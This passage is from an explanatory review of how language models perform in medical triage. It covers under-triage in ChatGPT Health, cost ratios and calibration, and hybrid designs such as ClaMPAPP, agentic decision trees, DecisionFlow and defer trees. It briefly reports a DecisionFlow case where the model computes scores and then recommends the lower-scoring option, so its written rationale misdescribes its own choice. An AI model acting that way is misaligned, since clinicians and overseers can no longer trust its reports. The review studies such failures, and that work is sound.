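| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

This is strong evidence that the format can produce apparent failures in some models. But the results changed when the researchers used the original study's exact prompts, which also required a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of both the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, while Claude Opus did so in only 7 asthma variants and 9 ketoacidosis variants. Removing the exam-style instructions step by step helped some models and harmed others. The reply's title is too strong, because the format's effect depends on the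 model and the rest of the prompt. Another limitation is that two language models scored the free-text answers, with no clinician checking them.

A follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026; earlier titled *Internal representation, not clinical knowledge*), examined the internals of three small open models. It gave them 60 cases with the multiple-choice instructions and without them (free text). On cases in natural language, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55% to 72% with free text, but the larger Gemma 3 12B's fell from 82% to 72%. Qwen3-8B's also fell, by 7 percentage points, though this could be chance.

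The researchers then trained simple classifiers to recognise emergencies from the models' internal activity. While a model was reading the case, the classifiers' AUC for ranking emergencies above other cases was between 0.95 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Just before the model chose a letter, the AUC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen.

A model can therefore contain information about urgency that is hard to find at the point where it answers. The AUC was about as low just before the free-text answers, so the multiple-choice format alone does not explain the drop. Even when a classifier succeeds, the model may not use the same information. When the researchers altered the smaller Gemma's internal features associated with the format, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

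### From a probability to a decision

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ChatGPT Health cases by separating two parts of a triage decision, the probability that the patient needs emergency care and the cost ratio. The cost ratio is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral.

Let $p$ be the probability of an emergency, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing one (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the cost of an unnecessary referral (a false positive). Referring the patient has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{FP}$, because the referral is wasted only if there is no emergency. Not referring has an expected cost of $pC_{FN}$. Referral is the cheaper choice when

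$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

Adding $pC_{FP}$ to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09, at a ratio of 10 to 1, and 1/6, or about 0.17, at 5 to 1. Suppose a patient has a 12% chance of needing emergency care. Referral then has an expected loss of 0.88. Keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of 1.2 at 10 to 1, so the rule recommends referral, but only 0.6 at 5 to 1, so the rule recommends staying at home.

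Two doctors who agree on the 12% can therefore disagree about the referral without either making a medical mistake. Yamin and colleagues point out that hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis already accept many false alarms to avoid missed cases. START's cut-off of 30 breaths a minute also implies a trade-off between the two errors, although it doesn't appear in the flowchart.

### Working backwards from the model's choices

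The same rule can reveal a model's cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues gave the model a set of cases, including a 58-year-old man who has passed red urine once, without pain, and now feels fine. For each case, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department, yes or no.

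If a model refers everyone to whom it gives a probability above 0.2 and nobody below it, its threshold is 0.2 and its implied cost ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Real answers do not divide so neatly, so the researchers fitted a logistic model, which can take this form:

$$P(\text{refer}) = \sigma\big(\lambda\,[\,p\,C_{FN} - (1-p)\,C_{FP}\,]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the kidney models, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the decisions change around the threshold. The model is equally likely to refer or not when the two expected costs are equal. Doubling both costs and halving $\lambda$ leaves the curve unchanged, so the method can recover only the ratio of the costs.

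An implied ratio describes the model's behaviour but doesn't show that the model calculates costs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges that the method cannot identify the internal mechanism.

### Good rankings and different defaults

The main analysis covered 576 of the 960 cases, excluding those where the doctors considered either emergency care or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours acceptable. Models from the GPT, Claude and DeepSeek families ranked these 576 cases well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. The models included GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on.

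The models' decisions differed more than their rankings did. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients. Without instructions on how to weigh the two errors, the other model families caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other patients. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against referring people rather than an inability to recognise who was ill.

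This explanation is incomplete. Lowering a threshold normally catches more emergencies but also raises more false alarms. Here unnecessary referrals did not increase, so something other than the threshold must also have improved. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than would be possible using GPT-5-mini's probabilities at the same rate of false alarms, and suggest that its decisions may not have reflected one consistent set of priorities.

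A cost ratio also does not explain when ChatGPT Health shows its crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared in all 16 variants of one scenario about suicidal thoughts, but in none when they added normal test results.

In other tests, models seem to differ in how well they recognise warning signs. Xiao and colleagues checked whether models identified every warning sign in 50 high-risk questions about breathing. ChatGPT-5.5 did so in 44, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 39 and Grok 4.1 in 34. The models that did so less often also under-triaged more questions. A hospital should not assume that changing the cost ratio would correct all of these errors.

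Yamin and colleagues also recovered the default ratios of six models, each at three levels of reasoning. Every ratio gave more weight to a missed emergency than to an unnecessary referral, some moderately more and others much more. Changing only the reasoning level could shift the ratio, so a hospital that switched off reasoning to save money could change its referral policy.

### Stating the ratio in the prompt

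The simplest remedy is to tell the model which ratio to use. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and compared each with the ratio implied by the model's decisions.

GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning on followed the instructions closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded when reasoning was off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the requested direction, but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Giving the models the probability threshold instead of the costs produced similar results.

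These prompts were more technical than most hospital guidance. The example printed in the paper includes the two costs as numbers, a mention of training in decision analysis and a request for the choice that minimises expected cost. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a model would respond if a hospital simply told it to err on the side of caution.

Even a model that responds well does not always decide in line with its own stated probability and implied ratio. Across models and prompts, generally 80% to 100% of decisions matched the rule those two numbers produce. At 80%, the ratio does not explain the decision for one patient in five.

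### Applying the threshold outside the model

A hospital could instead ask the model only for a probability and have ordinary software compare it with a published threshold. The software would apply the ratio exactly, and anyone could check the comparison. But the result would still depend on the model's estimate. If a relative's reassuring remark lowered that estimate from 0.12 to 0.08, the patient would no longer be referred under the 10 to 1 rule.

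The threshold formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of patients given a probability of 0.2 turn out to be emergencies. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every probability would leave the order unchanged but move many patients below the threshold. Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested were poorly calibrated.

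Suppose a hospital's doctors review 200 past cases and compare the model's estimates with what the patients needed:

| Model's estimate | Patients | Emergencies | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.12 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| 0.40 | 40 | 30 | 75% |

A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the estimate and the actual rate, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

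$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of patients in group $b$, $N$ the total, $\bar{p}_b$ the average estimate and $\bar{y}_b$ the actual rate. The formula gives 0.14 for this hospital.

If the hospital chooses a ratio of 5 to 1, the formula gives a threshold of 0.17, so only the 40 patients in the bottom row go to the emergency department. This misses 20 emergencies and causes 10 unnecessary referrals, for a weighted total of 5 × 20 + 10 = 110. A threshold of 0.10 also refers the middle group, which reduces the missed emergencies to 2, raises the unnecessary referrals to 52, and lowers the weighted total to 62. The hospital should therefore use the lower threshold, even though its values have not changed. A threshold of 0.10 would normally correspond to a ratio of 9 to 1, but here it compensates for estimates that are too low.

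Yamin and colleagues propose finding the threshold this way, from a modest sample of cases that local doctors have reviewed. The hospital can then apply the threshold outside the model or put the adjusted ratio in the prompt.

The example also shows why an implied ratio can mislead. A model that gives these estimates and refers patients above 0.17 appears to treat a missed emergency as five times as bad as a wasted referral. But it keeps people with a 30% risk at home, which someone with that ratio would never do if they knew the real risk. Poor calibration of this kind may help explain why Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini caught only 42% of emergencies on a larger set of cases, even though all the default ratios leaned towards safety.

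Reviewing cases takes work, and a small sample is unreliable when emergencies are rare. If 5% of patients are emergencies, 200 reviewed cases contain about ten, and one or two unusual patients could change the best threshold. The hospital would also have to repeat the review when the model or the mix of patients changed. Yamin and colleagues chose their best thresholds using the same cases on which they plotted the results, so the thresholds would probably perform somewhat worse on new patients.

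### How far the test cases go

The 576 cases in the main analysis are variations on only 18 scenarios, and all the emergencies come from two of those, asthma and ketoacidosis. An AUC of 0.99 means that a model almost always ranked variants of these two above variants of the other 16. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model would rank heart attacks or sepsis. One reviewer of the original study made a related point, that the tool's 960 tests were not really separate if changing a patient's race or gender hardly affected its answers.

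Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, 640 of which they counted as emergencies, and AUCs fell to between 0.88 and 0.94 for the models with high reasoning. But in 448 of those 640 cases, the doctors had accepted either immediate emergency care or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Counting those 448 as emergencies makes every decision to wait an error, so the answer key for this set already includes a preference for caution, one of the things the analysis was supposed to measure separately.

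The researchers could not rerun ChatGPT Health either. The tested version is no longer publicly accessible, and OpenAI has not disclosed the product's hidden instructions or safeguards. GPT-5-mini's decisions resembled ChatGPT Health's more than any other model's did, but that doesn't establish why ChatGPT Health gave its advice.

Clinicians also wrote all the cases as tidy summaries. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that real patients do not know which details matter, and argues that training teaches models to continue the text they are given, not to notice what is missing. If a patient with chest pain doesn't mention that it spreads to his arm, the model may give a probability that is reasonable given his message but too low for his actual condition. A threshold cannot correct this error unless the system first asks him whether the pain spreads.

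A single cost ratio counts every missed emergency as equally bad. A 12% chance of a torn aorta and a 12% chance of mild ketoacidosis lead to the same decision, although a day's delay is likely to be far more dangerous with the aorta. A hospital could set separate ratios for different conditions, but it would need a probability for each condition, and doctors would have to agree on each ratio.

### Why one ratio cannot settle a claim between patients

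The threshold rule decides whether one patient should go to hospital. The thief and the person who tried to stop him both need to go, and the medic has to decide who goes first. For a given patient, the expected benefit of referral is

$$p\,C_{FN} - (1-p)\,C_{FP} = p\,(C_{FN}+C_{FP}) - C_{FP}$$

This always increases with $p$, so changing the ratio can never make the rule take desert into account. If the ambulance has one place, and the thief has a 90% chance of needing emergency care and the defender 60%, the rule will choose the thief whether the ratio is 1 to 1 or 100 to 1.

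The hospital could make it count by giving each person a different ratio. Suppose it scores the harm of an unnecessary referral as 1, and the harm of a missed emergency as 10 for the defender and 5 for the thief. The expected net benefit of referral is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 = 5.6 for the defender and 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 = 4.4 for the thief, so the defender goes first. But the decision now depends on the judgement that missing the defender's emergency is twice as bad. Agreement that missed emergencies are worse than unnecessary referrals doesn't support that judgement, and people who think doctors should consider only medical status would reject it.

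Using the same ratio of missed emergencies to wasted referrals for everyone values all patients equally, but it can still produce unequal results. If a model's estimates run lower for one group, the same threshold might catch 80 of every 100 emergencies in that group and 95 of every 100 in the other. A lower threshold for the first group could even out the misses, but two patients with the same estimate could then get different decisions. Choosing a ratio doesn't settle whether it matters more to miss equally few emergencies in each group or to treat patients with the same estimate alike. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race on under-triage, but they saw so few errors that their results were also compatible with a large effect.

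Duties can also restrict what staff may do, whatever the expected costs. When the woman in labour refused a caesarean, a high probability of harm and a high cost ratio would both have favoured operating. But someone who believes that a capable adult's refusal is decisive would oppose operating however high those numbers were. Similarly, a medic may feel bound to stay with the robber already in the ambulance even if the clerk is more likely to be an emergency.

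Supporters of the decision-theoretic approach can reply that it allows costs for more than two kinds of error. A hospital could add costs for overriding a refusal, abandoning a patient and treating groups unequally. With enough terms and exceptions, such a list might reproduce most moral views, but people would have to write and defend every entry. Fitting a single ratio to a model's choices would not reveal those entries. A model that always referred the defender at 0.12 and never the thief would follow a clear moral rule, but it would look inconsistent on Yamin and colleagues' measure.

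## Can a language model be combined with a decision layer that people can inspect?

A hospital that asks a language model for a probability and compares it with a published threshold has built a small hybrid. The model assesses the case, and a decision layer applies an explicit rule to turn that assessment into a choice. One threshold can't settle a dispute between the thief and the defender, so researchers have tried larger decision layers. In some designs, the language model only fills in a form. In others, it answers a question at each branch of a tree or scores every option on named values. Two other designs could include a language model but don't need one: trees that pass hard cases on, and pairs of independent judges whose disagreements go to another person.

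### Filling in a form

Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, describe ClaMPAPP, a system for children with suspected appendicitis. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads a note about the child and fills in a form with 36 fields, such as temperature, nausea and the diameter of the appendix on ultrasound.
2. Ordinary software blanks out implausible values, such as a temperature above 42°C.
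3. XGBoost, an algorithm that adds up the outputs of many small trees, calculates a risk of appendicitis from the form.
4. The language model writes a summary of the risk and the completed fields for the doctor.

The researchers trained XGBoost on data from 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg. They then tested the whole system on 202 other children from Regensburg and 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf, alongside language models that made the diagnosis themselves.

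| System | Regensburg: missed (of 86) | Regensburg: false alarms (of 116) | Düsseldorf: missed (of 230) | Düsseldorf: false alarms (of 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP | 2 | 28 | 15 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 21 | 47 | 57 | 31 |
| OpenAI o3-pro | 7 | 43 | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 34 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 26 | 76 | 13 |

Having the same small model only fill in the form, instead of making the diagnosis, reduced the number of missed appendicitis cases in Regensburg from 21 to 2. Some of this improvement must come from the 580 past patients, since the language models apparently had no examples to learn from. In Düsseldorf, ClaMPAPP missed 63 fewer children than GPT-5.5 but raised 33 more false alarms. ClaMPAPP's result is better unless a missed appendicitis is only about half as bad as a false alarm, or less.

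There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. ClaMPAPP's Düsseldorf results exactly match the totals the paper gives for a different algorithm, LightGBM, run on the hospital's original tables, and the paper does not explain why. The form also includes the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows when a child arrives. If XGBoost relied on it, the test overstates what the system could do at triage. Readers can spot this second problem from the form's list of fields.

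Bateni and Abdolali also swapped the two halves of each note. In Regensburg, the swap lowered Llama's accuracy alone from 66% to 48%, and ClaMPAPP's from 85% to 81%. The form therefore removed most of the order effect. In Düsseldorf, the swap raised ClaMPAPP's false alarms from 43 to 54, and GPT-5.5 overtook it on accuracy, with 80% against ClaMPAPP's 76%.

People can inspect ClaMPAPP's form but not its rule, because XGBoost combines too many trees to read. The researchers also tried readable models on the original tables. In Düsseldorf, a single decision tree missed appendicitis in 42 children and XGBoost missed it in 19, with almost the same number of false alarms. A logistic model missed it in 14 but raised 52 false alarms, compared with XGBoost's 38. A hospital there that considered a missed appendicitis at least three times as bad as a false alarm would have done better with the logistic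 model. In Regensburg, XGBoost was clearly better than both.

### Small errors on a long form

A language model can make mistakes on a long form, just as people do with COMPAS. If it reads each of six fields correctly 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 17% of cases ($1 - 0.97^6$) reach the rule with at least one error. With ClaMPAPP's 36 fields, that share rises to about 67%.

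The notes in the ClaMPAPP study show how small error rates add up. The hospitals had released tables, not notes, so the researchers put each child's data into a template and had Llama rewrite it as natural prose. They then checked about 20 facts in each of 31 rewritten notes. Only 3.4% of the facts were wrong or missing, but 17 of the 31 notes had at least one fault. These errors arose when the notes were written, and the language model could make more when it reads them.

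Many errors don't change the decision. If the model records the woman from the bus crash as breathing 26 times a minute instead of 24, START still tags her red. But if it wrongly records that she squeezed the responder's hand, START tags her yellow. If one faulty form in four led to a different decision, about 4% of cases in the six-field example would get the wrong result. ClaMPAPP gives a rough idea of the loss of accuracy in practice. In Regensburg, XGBoost was right about 90% of the time with the original tables and 85% of the time when its data came through the notes.

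Errors may also cluster in long or confusing notes. Fewer patients would then have a faulty form, but the faulty forms would contain more mistakes.

Checks for implausible values don't catch plausible mistakes. Suppose a medic at the car accident dictates, "The first man was breathing at 34, down to 28 once we sat him up. Neither can walk." The first man is the thief, and his other signs are normal. If the model enters 34, START tags him red and the defender yellow, so the thief goes first. If it enters 28, both men are yellow and START doesn't rank them. Both numbers pass the range check, and START has no rule about which of two readings to use. The medic could notice the problem by reading the completed form, which would be harder if the model had output only a colour.

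*A Novel Architecture for Symbolic Reasoning with Decision Trees and LLM Agents* (Kiruluta, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement. One module converts a patient's record into structured facts, a decision tree returns a result and the path that led to it, and a language model interprets unclear notes and suggests what to do next. A coordinating program selects which module to use and resolves conflicts between them.

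Kiruluta reports gains of 5% to 7% over earlier systems on tests of logic, school mathematics and visual puzzles. He describes clinical triage as an application, but none of those tests involves patients. The coordinating program is the weak point for inspection. If the tree assigns yellow and the language model assigns red, the patient's colour depends on the program's priority rules. Kiruluta suggests that the program could be a trained network, in which case people could read the tree but couldn't tell when the system would follow it.

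### A question at every branch

Someone has to decide what goes on a form. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, have the language model find the questions. Their Agentic Classification Tree has the shape of an ordinary decision tree, but each branch asks a yes-or-no question in plain language, which the model answers after reading the text. The tree learns its questions from past cases:

1. It starts with an almost empty question, whether the example belongs to the "positive class".
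2. The language model answers this for every training case, and software calculates the Gini impurity of the two resulting groups.
3. The model compares the cases that the question sorted correctly with those it sorted wrongly, and describes what distinguishes them.
4. The model rewrites the question using that description. After 10 or 20 rounds, the software keeps the version with the lowest impurity.
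5. The procedure starts again within each group, usually to a depth of three or four questions.

In one example, the texts described patients with either tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis. The first question left an impurity of 0.495, hardly better than chance. The model replaced it with a question about severe symptoms "such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever", which lowered the impurity to 0.470, and then with one about coughing up blood alone, which lowered it to 0.468. No single question separates the two illnesses well, so the tree also needs its later branches.

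With GPT-4.1 Mini, the finished tree classified 82% of new tuberculosis and sinusitis cases correctly, compared with 61% when the same model reasoned step by step and answered directly. Across four small models, however, the tree averaged 73%, while a set of if-then rules based on which words appear in the text got 80%. On film reviews, where irony and negation matter, the word rules got 75% and the tree got 95%. A hospital whose notes use a fixed vocabulary may therefore gain little from using a language model at each branch.

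These trees are easy to read. On the tuberculosis data, a case passed through about three questions of around 80 characters each. But the model may still answer those questions inconsistently, as Grari and colleagues acknowledge. If each of three answers matches the model's usual one 97% of the time, about 9% of cases will take a different branch at least once. A wrong answer to the first question also sends a patient to follow-up questions designed for other people.

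Suppose a hospital trained such a tree on doctors' past choices between pairs of patients. The tree's first question might be whether one patient is more badly hurt, and its second, if neither is, whether either was injured while committing a crime. An ordinary tree could include the second question only if someone had put a column for crimes in the data, but this tree would not need one. The hospital could see from the second question that the doctors had been considering what patients deserved, and could delete it. If the hospital kept the question, the language model would have to classify unclear cases, such as a man injured while running off with a bag that he says is his.

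### Scoring each option

DecisionFlow, the system that Chen and colleagues built, gives the language model more to do. The model lists the relevant facts about each option, which the paper calls attributes. It then gives each attribute a weight from 0 to 1 for its relevance to a target value, such as high moral desert, and discards those below 0.3. Finally, it scores the options on the remaining attributes. The total for option $a$ is

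$$U(a) = \sum_j w_{aj}\, s_{aj}$$

where $s_{aj}$ is the option's score on attribute $j$ and $w_{aj}$ is the weight. The option with the highest total should win, and the model writes an explanation based on the weights and scores.

The researchers tested this on moral decisions. GPT-4o wrote new versions of Hu and colleagues' 62 triage scenarios, and the researchers selected 200 by hand. The scoring was the same as in the original study. The results for GPT-4o were as follows:

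| Method | High targets | Low targets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 88% | 22% | 55% |
| Majority of three answers | 89% | 50% | 69% |
| DecisionFlow | 91% | 68% | 79% |

Nearly all of the gain is on the low targets, such as low moral desert, which means ignoring what people deserve. Models tend to choose the "high" option whatever their instructions. The older GPT-4, answering immediately, matched 85.5% of high targets and 14.5% of low ones, which is what a model would score if it ignored the target and chose the same options both times. Listing and weighing the facts seems to help models follow the instruction. The effect depends on the model, though. For Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionFlow's average was only 0.4 points above the majority vote's.

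It also depends heavily on the cut-off for discarding attributes. With GPT-4o, the average was 60% at a cut-off of 0.1, 79% at 0.3 and 62% at 0.5. If the researchers chose 0.3 because it did best on these 200 scenarios, the system would probably do worse on new ones. Three people checked a sample of 80 decisions (40 of them medical) step by step and found the most faults in the weighting, scoring and discarding of attributes.

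One of the paper's examples shows why the numbers need reading. After a bombing, a paramedic can save either a young woman who is likely to bleed to death or the suspected bomber, who has stopped breathing but would recover quickly. The target is high utilitarianism. DecisionFlow gave the woman 0.6 for the seriousness of her condition and 0.1 for her chance of survival, and gave the bomber 0.9 for both:

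$$U(\text{woman}) = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.625$$

$$U(\text{bomber}) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 1.62$$

The weight on survival is 0.85 for the woman and 0.9 for the bomber. Even if she had matched the bomber's scores of 0.9 on both attributes, her total would have been 1.575 and she would still have lost. A hospital could not defend valuing one person's survival more than another's without a reason, and the example includes none. Because the weights are visible, someone can catch this and require the same weight for everyone.

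In another logged case, the model calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 and then recommended the option with 1.17. A line of ordinary code would have picked the higher number. A decision layer that exists only as text written by the language model describes a rule that the model may not follow.

Kitware, a software company in DARPA's In the Moment programme, describes a system in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that uses a language model to rate how strongly each option reflects each decision-maker attribute and to give a written reason for each rating. A formula then selects the option whose ratings are closest to a target, which can be set to match a particular medic. The model is first given a few rated examples, a method Kitware presented in its paper *Steerable Pluralism*. Kitware says the system outperformed baseline models and earned more trust in the programme's first phase, but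 its account gives no figures for either claim.

Suppose a medic's target is 0.7 for moral desert and 0.8 for medical urgency. With invented ratings for the car accident, the distances would be:

| | Moral desert | Medical urgency | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| Treat the defender | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

The defender's option is closer, so the defender goes first. A medic with a desert target of 0.2 would treat the thief first.

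Anyone who reads this formula can also see that it penalizes an option for exceeding the target as well as for falling short. If only urgency counted and the target were 0.7, the system would rank a patient rated 0.5 above one rated 1.0. Penalizing both directions may suit a moderate attitude to risk, but it makes no sense for urgency, so the hospital would need a rule that treats more urgency as better.

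### Has the moral judgement just moved?

Now suppose the medic's note describes "a man suspected of taking a bag" instead of "a thief", and the language model raises the desert rating for treating him from 0.1 to 0.5. His distance from the target falls to 0.22, so he goes first, even though the formula and the target haven't changed. A critic can fairly say that the model's rating decided this case and that the formula only made the decision look more objective.

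The problem is just as serious for a form with a field such as "responsible for the injury", which requires a verdict. To fill it in, someone must judge whether the man caused the accident, knew the risk and had a choice, and whether anything excuses him. People and language models can disagree about these judgments, as they did over knowledge of the risk in Hosseini and colleagues' kidney cases. A "yes" or "no" in the field would hide that disagreement.

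DecisionFlow's prompts deliberately introduce moral judgement at an earlier step, when the language model summarises the facts. In one prompt, an earthquake has trapped a rescue worker and a looter. The prompt sets high moral desert as the target before the model writes its summary, and includes an instruction to prioritise facts relevant to that target. With a different target, the model's summary of the same event could leave out the looting, so someone checking the summary should not treat it as a neutral record of what happened.

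Human protocols have a similar weakness. The Brazilian nurses who used the Manchester system had the most trouble choosing which sign or symptom applied, before they reached the flowchart's result. A hybrid at least records that step separately. The thief's family could challenge the entry "injured while committing a crime" without disputing the severity scores or the whole decision. The hospital could test each field by changing the order of the patients or replacing "thief" with "patient 1". It could also have two staff members complete the same field for a sample of cases.

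The form could also replace the verdict with narrower facts, such as whether the man had taken the bag, whether he ran into the road and whether the car could have stopped. A published rule would then define which answers amount to responsibility. This moves much of the moral judgement back into the decision layer but increases reading errors. If each field is read correctly 97% of the time, three fields produce a mistake in 9% of cases, compared with 3% for one field. Some terms will always need interpretation, such as "taken", which assumes that the bag was not his.

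A log records which label the rule used, but not why the model chose it. If a senior surgeon's remark influenced the label, the log may contain only the label and a plausible reason. Nobody will contest an entry at the roadside while two people are bleeding. A later appeal can correct the rule or the instructions for future patients, but it can't undo the delay for the person who waited.

The objection therefore shows that an explicit rule doesn't take moral judgement out of the language model, but the rule can still help people check a decision. When the model makes the whole decision, a critic has to rely on an explanation that may not describe how the model decided. When ordinary software applies a rule to a completed form, the critic can correct a wrong label and run the rule again to see whether the error changed the result.

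### Passing on the hard cases

Another option could be to use a tree only for the cases it handles well. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) trains small trees in which a branch can end in a decision or in "defer". Deferred cases go to a second tree, which may defer some of them again, and the few that remain go to an opaque model such as XGBoost.

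The training algorithm penalizes errors, extra questions and deferrals to the opaque model. Suppose 100 patients reach one branch of a tree. The tree would get 12 of them wrong, and the opaque model would get 5 wrong. If each deferral counts as 0.05 of an error, deferring all 100 gives a total penalty of 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10, which is less than 12, so these patients go to the opaque model. If each deferral counts as 0.1 of an error, the total is 15, so they stay with the tree. Setting the deferral penalty means deciding how much accuracy to give up for decisions that people can read.

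On Californian housing data, these trees matched XGBoost's 91% accuracy while deferring at most a quarter of cases. A single tree that never deferred was 89% accurate. The trees had to defer about 40% of cases to come within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets. Rudin, one of the researchers, somewhat qualifies her earlier argument in this paper by accepting that a single readable tree is less accurate than an opaque model on some datasets.

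None of the datasets involved moral judgements or language models. The opaque model's error rate on deferred cases can be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the cases they keep, partly because the trees pass on the hardest ones. Under this design, patients with straightforward cases get a rule they can read, while those with the most doubtful cases get an opaque decision that is more likely to be wrong.

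A hospital could send the deferred cases to a doctor instead. If 40% of cases were deferred, staff may have too many casualties to judge after a bombing. However, the hospital could publish exactly which kinds of case go to a doctor, and Daniels and Sabin might approve of that.

Deferral does not help with facts that the tree has no question for. The man who inhaled phosgene can walk, and casualties who can walk are usually in little danger, so a tree trained on ordinary accidents would tag him green without deferring. To detect the gas, the system needs a component that reads the whole case every time.

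### Two judges and a tie-breaker

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which a person and a machine judge every case independently. If they agree, their decision stands. Otherwise, a second person breaks the tie. A person has therefore always approved the final decision.

Let $h$ be the accuracy of each person and $m$ the accuracy of the machine. If their errors are independent, the final decision is right when the first person and the machine are both right, or when exactly one of them is right and the second person sides with the correct one:

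$$hm + h\,[\,h(1-m) + (1-h)m\,]$$

If people are right 80% of the time and the machine 85%, this method is right 91% of the time, which is better than the machine alone and slightly better than a majority vote of three people (90%). It also takes fewer human decisions, an average of 1.29 per case, because the person and the machine disagree in only 29% of cases. Three people voting one after another, and stopping when two agree, would need an average of 2.32.

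Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing sets of human and machine decisions about skin cancer, fake videos, world events and whether defendants would be rearrested. The procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and required 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

The procedure fails when the two judges make the same mistakes. If people and the machine are each right 80% of the time and err independently, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If they always err together, both are wrong in 20%, and the tie-breaker sees none of those cases. A relative's reassuring remark could mislead both a nurse and a language model. The first person must also decide before seeing the machine's answer, or their agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

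This design could help because trees and language models have different weaknesses. At the tanker crash, a responder using START would tag the walking man green. A language model that read "phosgene" in the report might recommend close observation, and the disagreement would bring in a second medic. None of these studies tested that combination. A hospital could save more staff time by letting START and the language model make the first two judgements on their own, but then no person would approve the cases on which they agreed.

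Moral disagreements are harder to settle this way, because two judges can differ without either being mistaken. Suppose the first medic follows START and chooses the thief, while a language model instructed to reward moral desert chooses the defender. The second medic would then decide according to her own values, and a colleague on the next shift might choose the other man. People wanted a rule to avoid this same unfairness. The hospital would need to publish a principle for tie-breakers to apply, such as considering only medical need.

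### Moral decisions, ordinary classification and live triage

Only the work on DecisionFlow and Kitware's system concerns moral decisions. The other results come from tasks with a checkable answer, such as whether a child had appendicitis, an email was spam or a defendant was arrested again. DecisionFlow's 79% is the share of cases in which it chose the option labelled with the requested value. This measures how well the system follows an instruction, but does not measure whether the instruction was right.

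None of these papers reports a test in live triage. Kitware created its patients with a physiology simulator. ClaMPAPP came closest to clinical practice because its data described real children, but the researchers tested it retrospectively, on notes that a language model had written from the hospitals' tables. Bateni and Abdolali warn that real notes contain abbreviations, typos and passages copied from earlier visits, and that their test probably makes reading the notes look easier than it is. A medic's note from a crash would also have gaps, and a model filling in the form would have to leave those fields blank instead of guessing.
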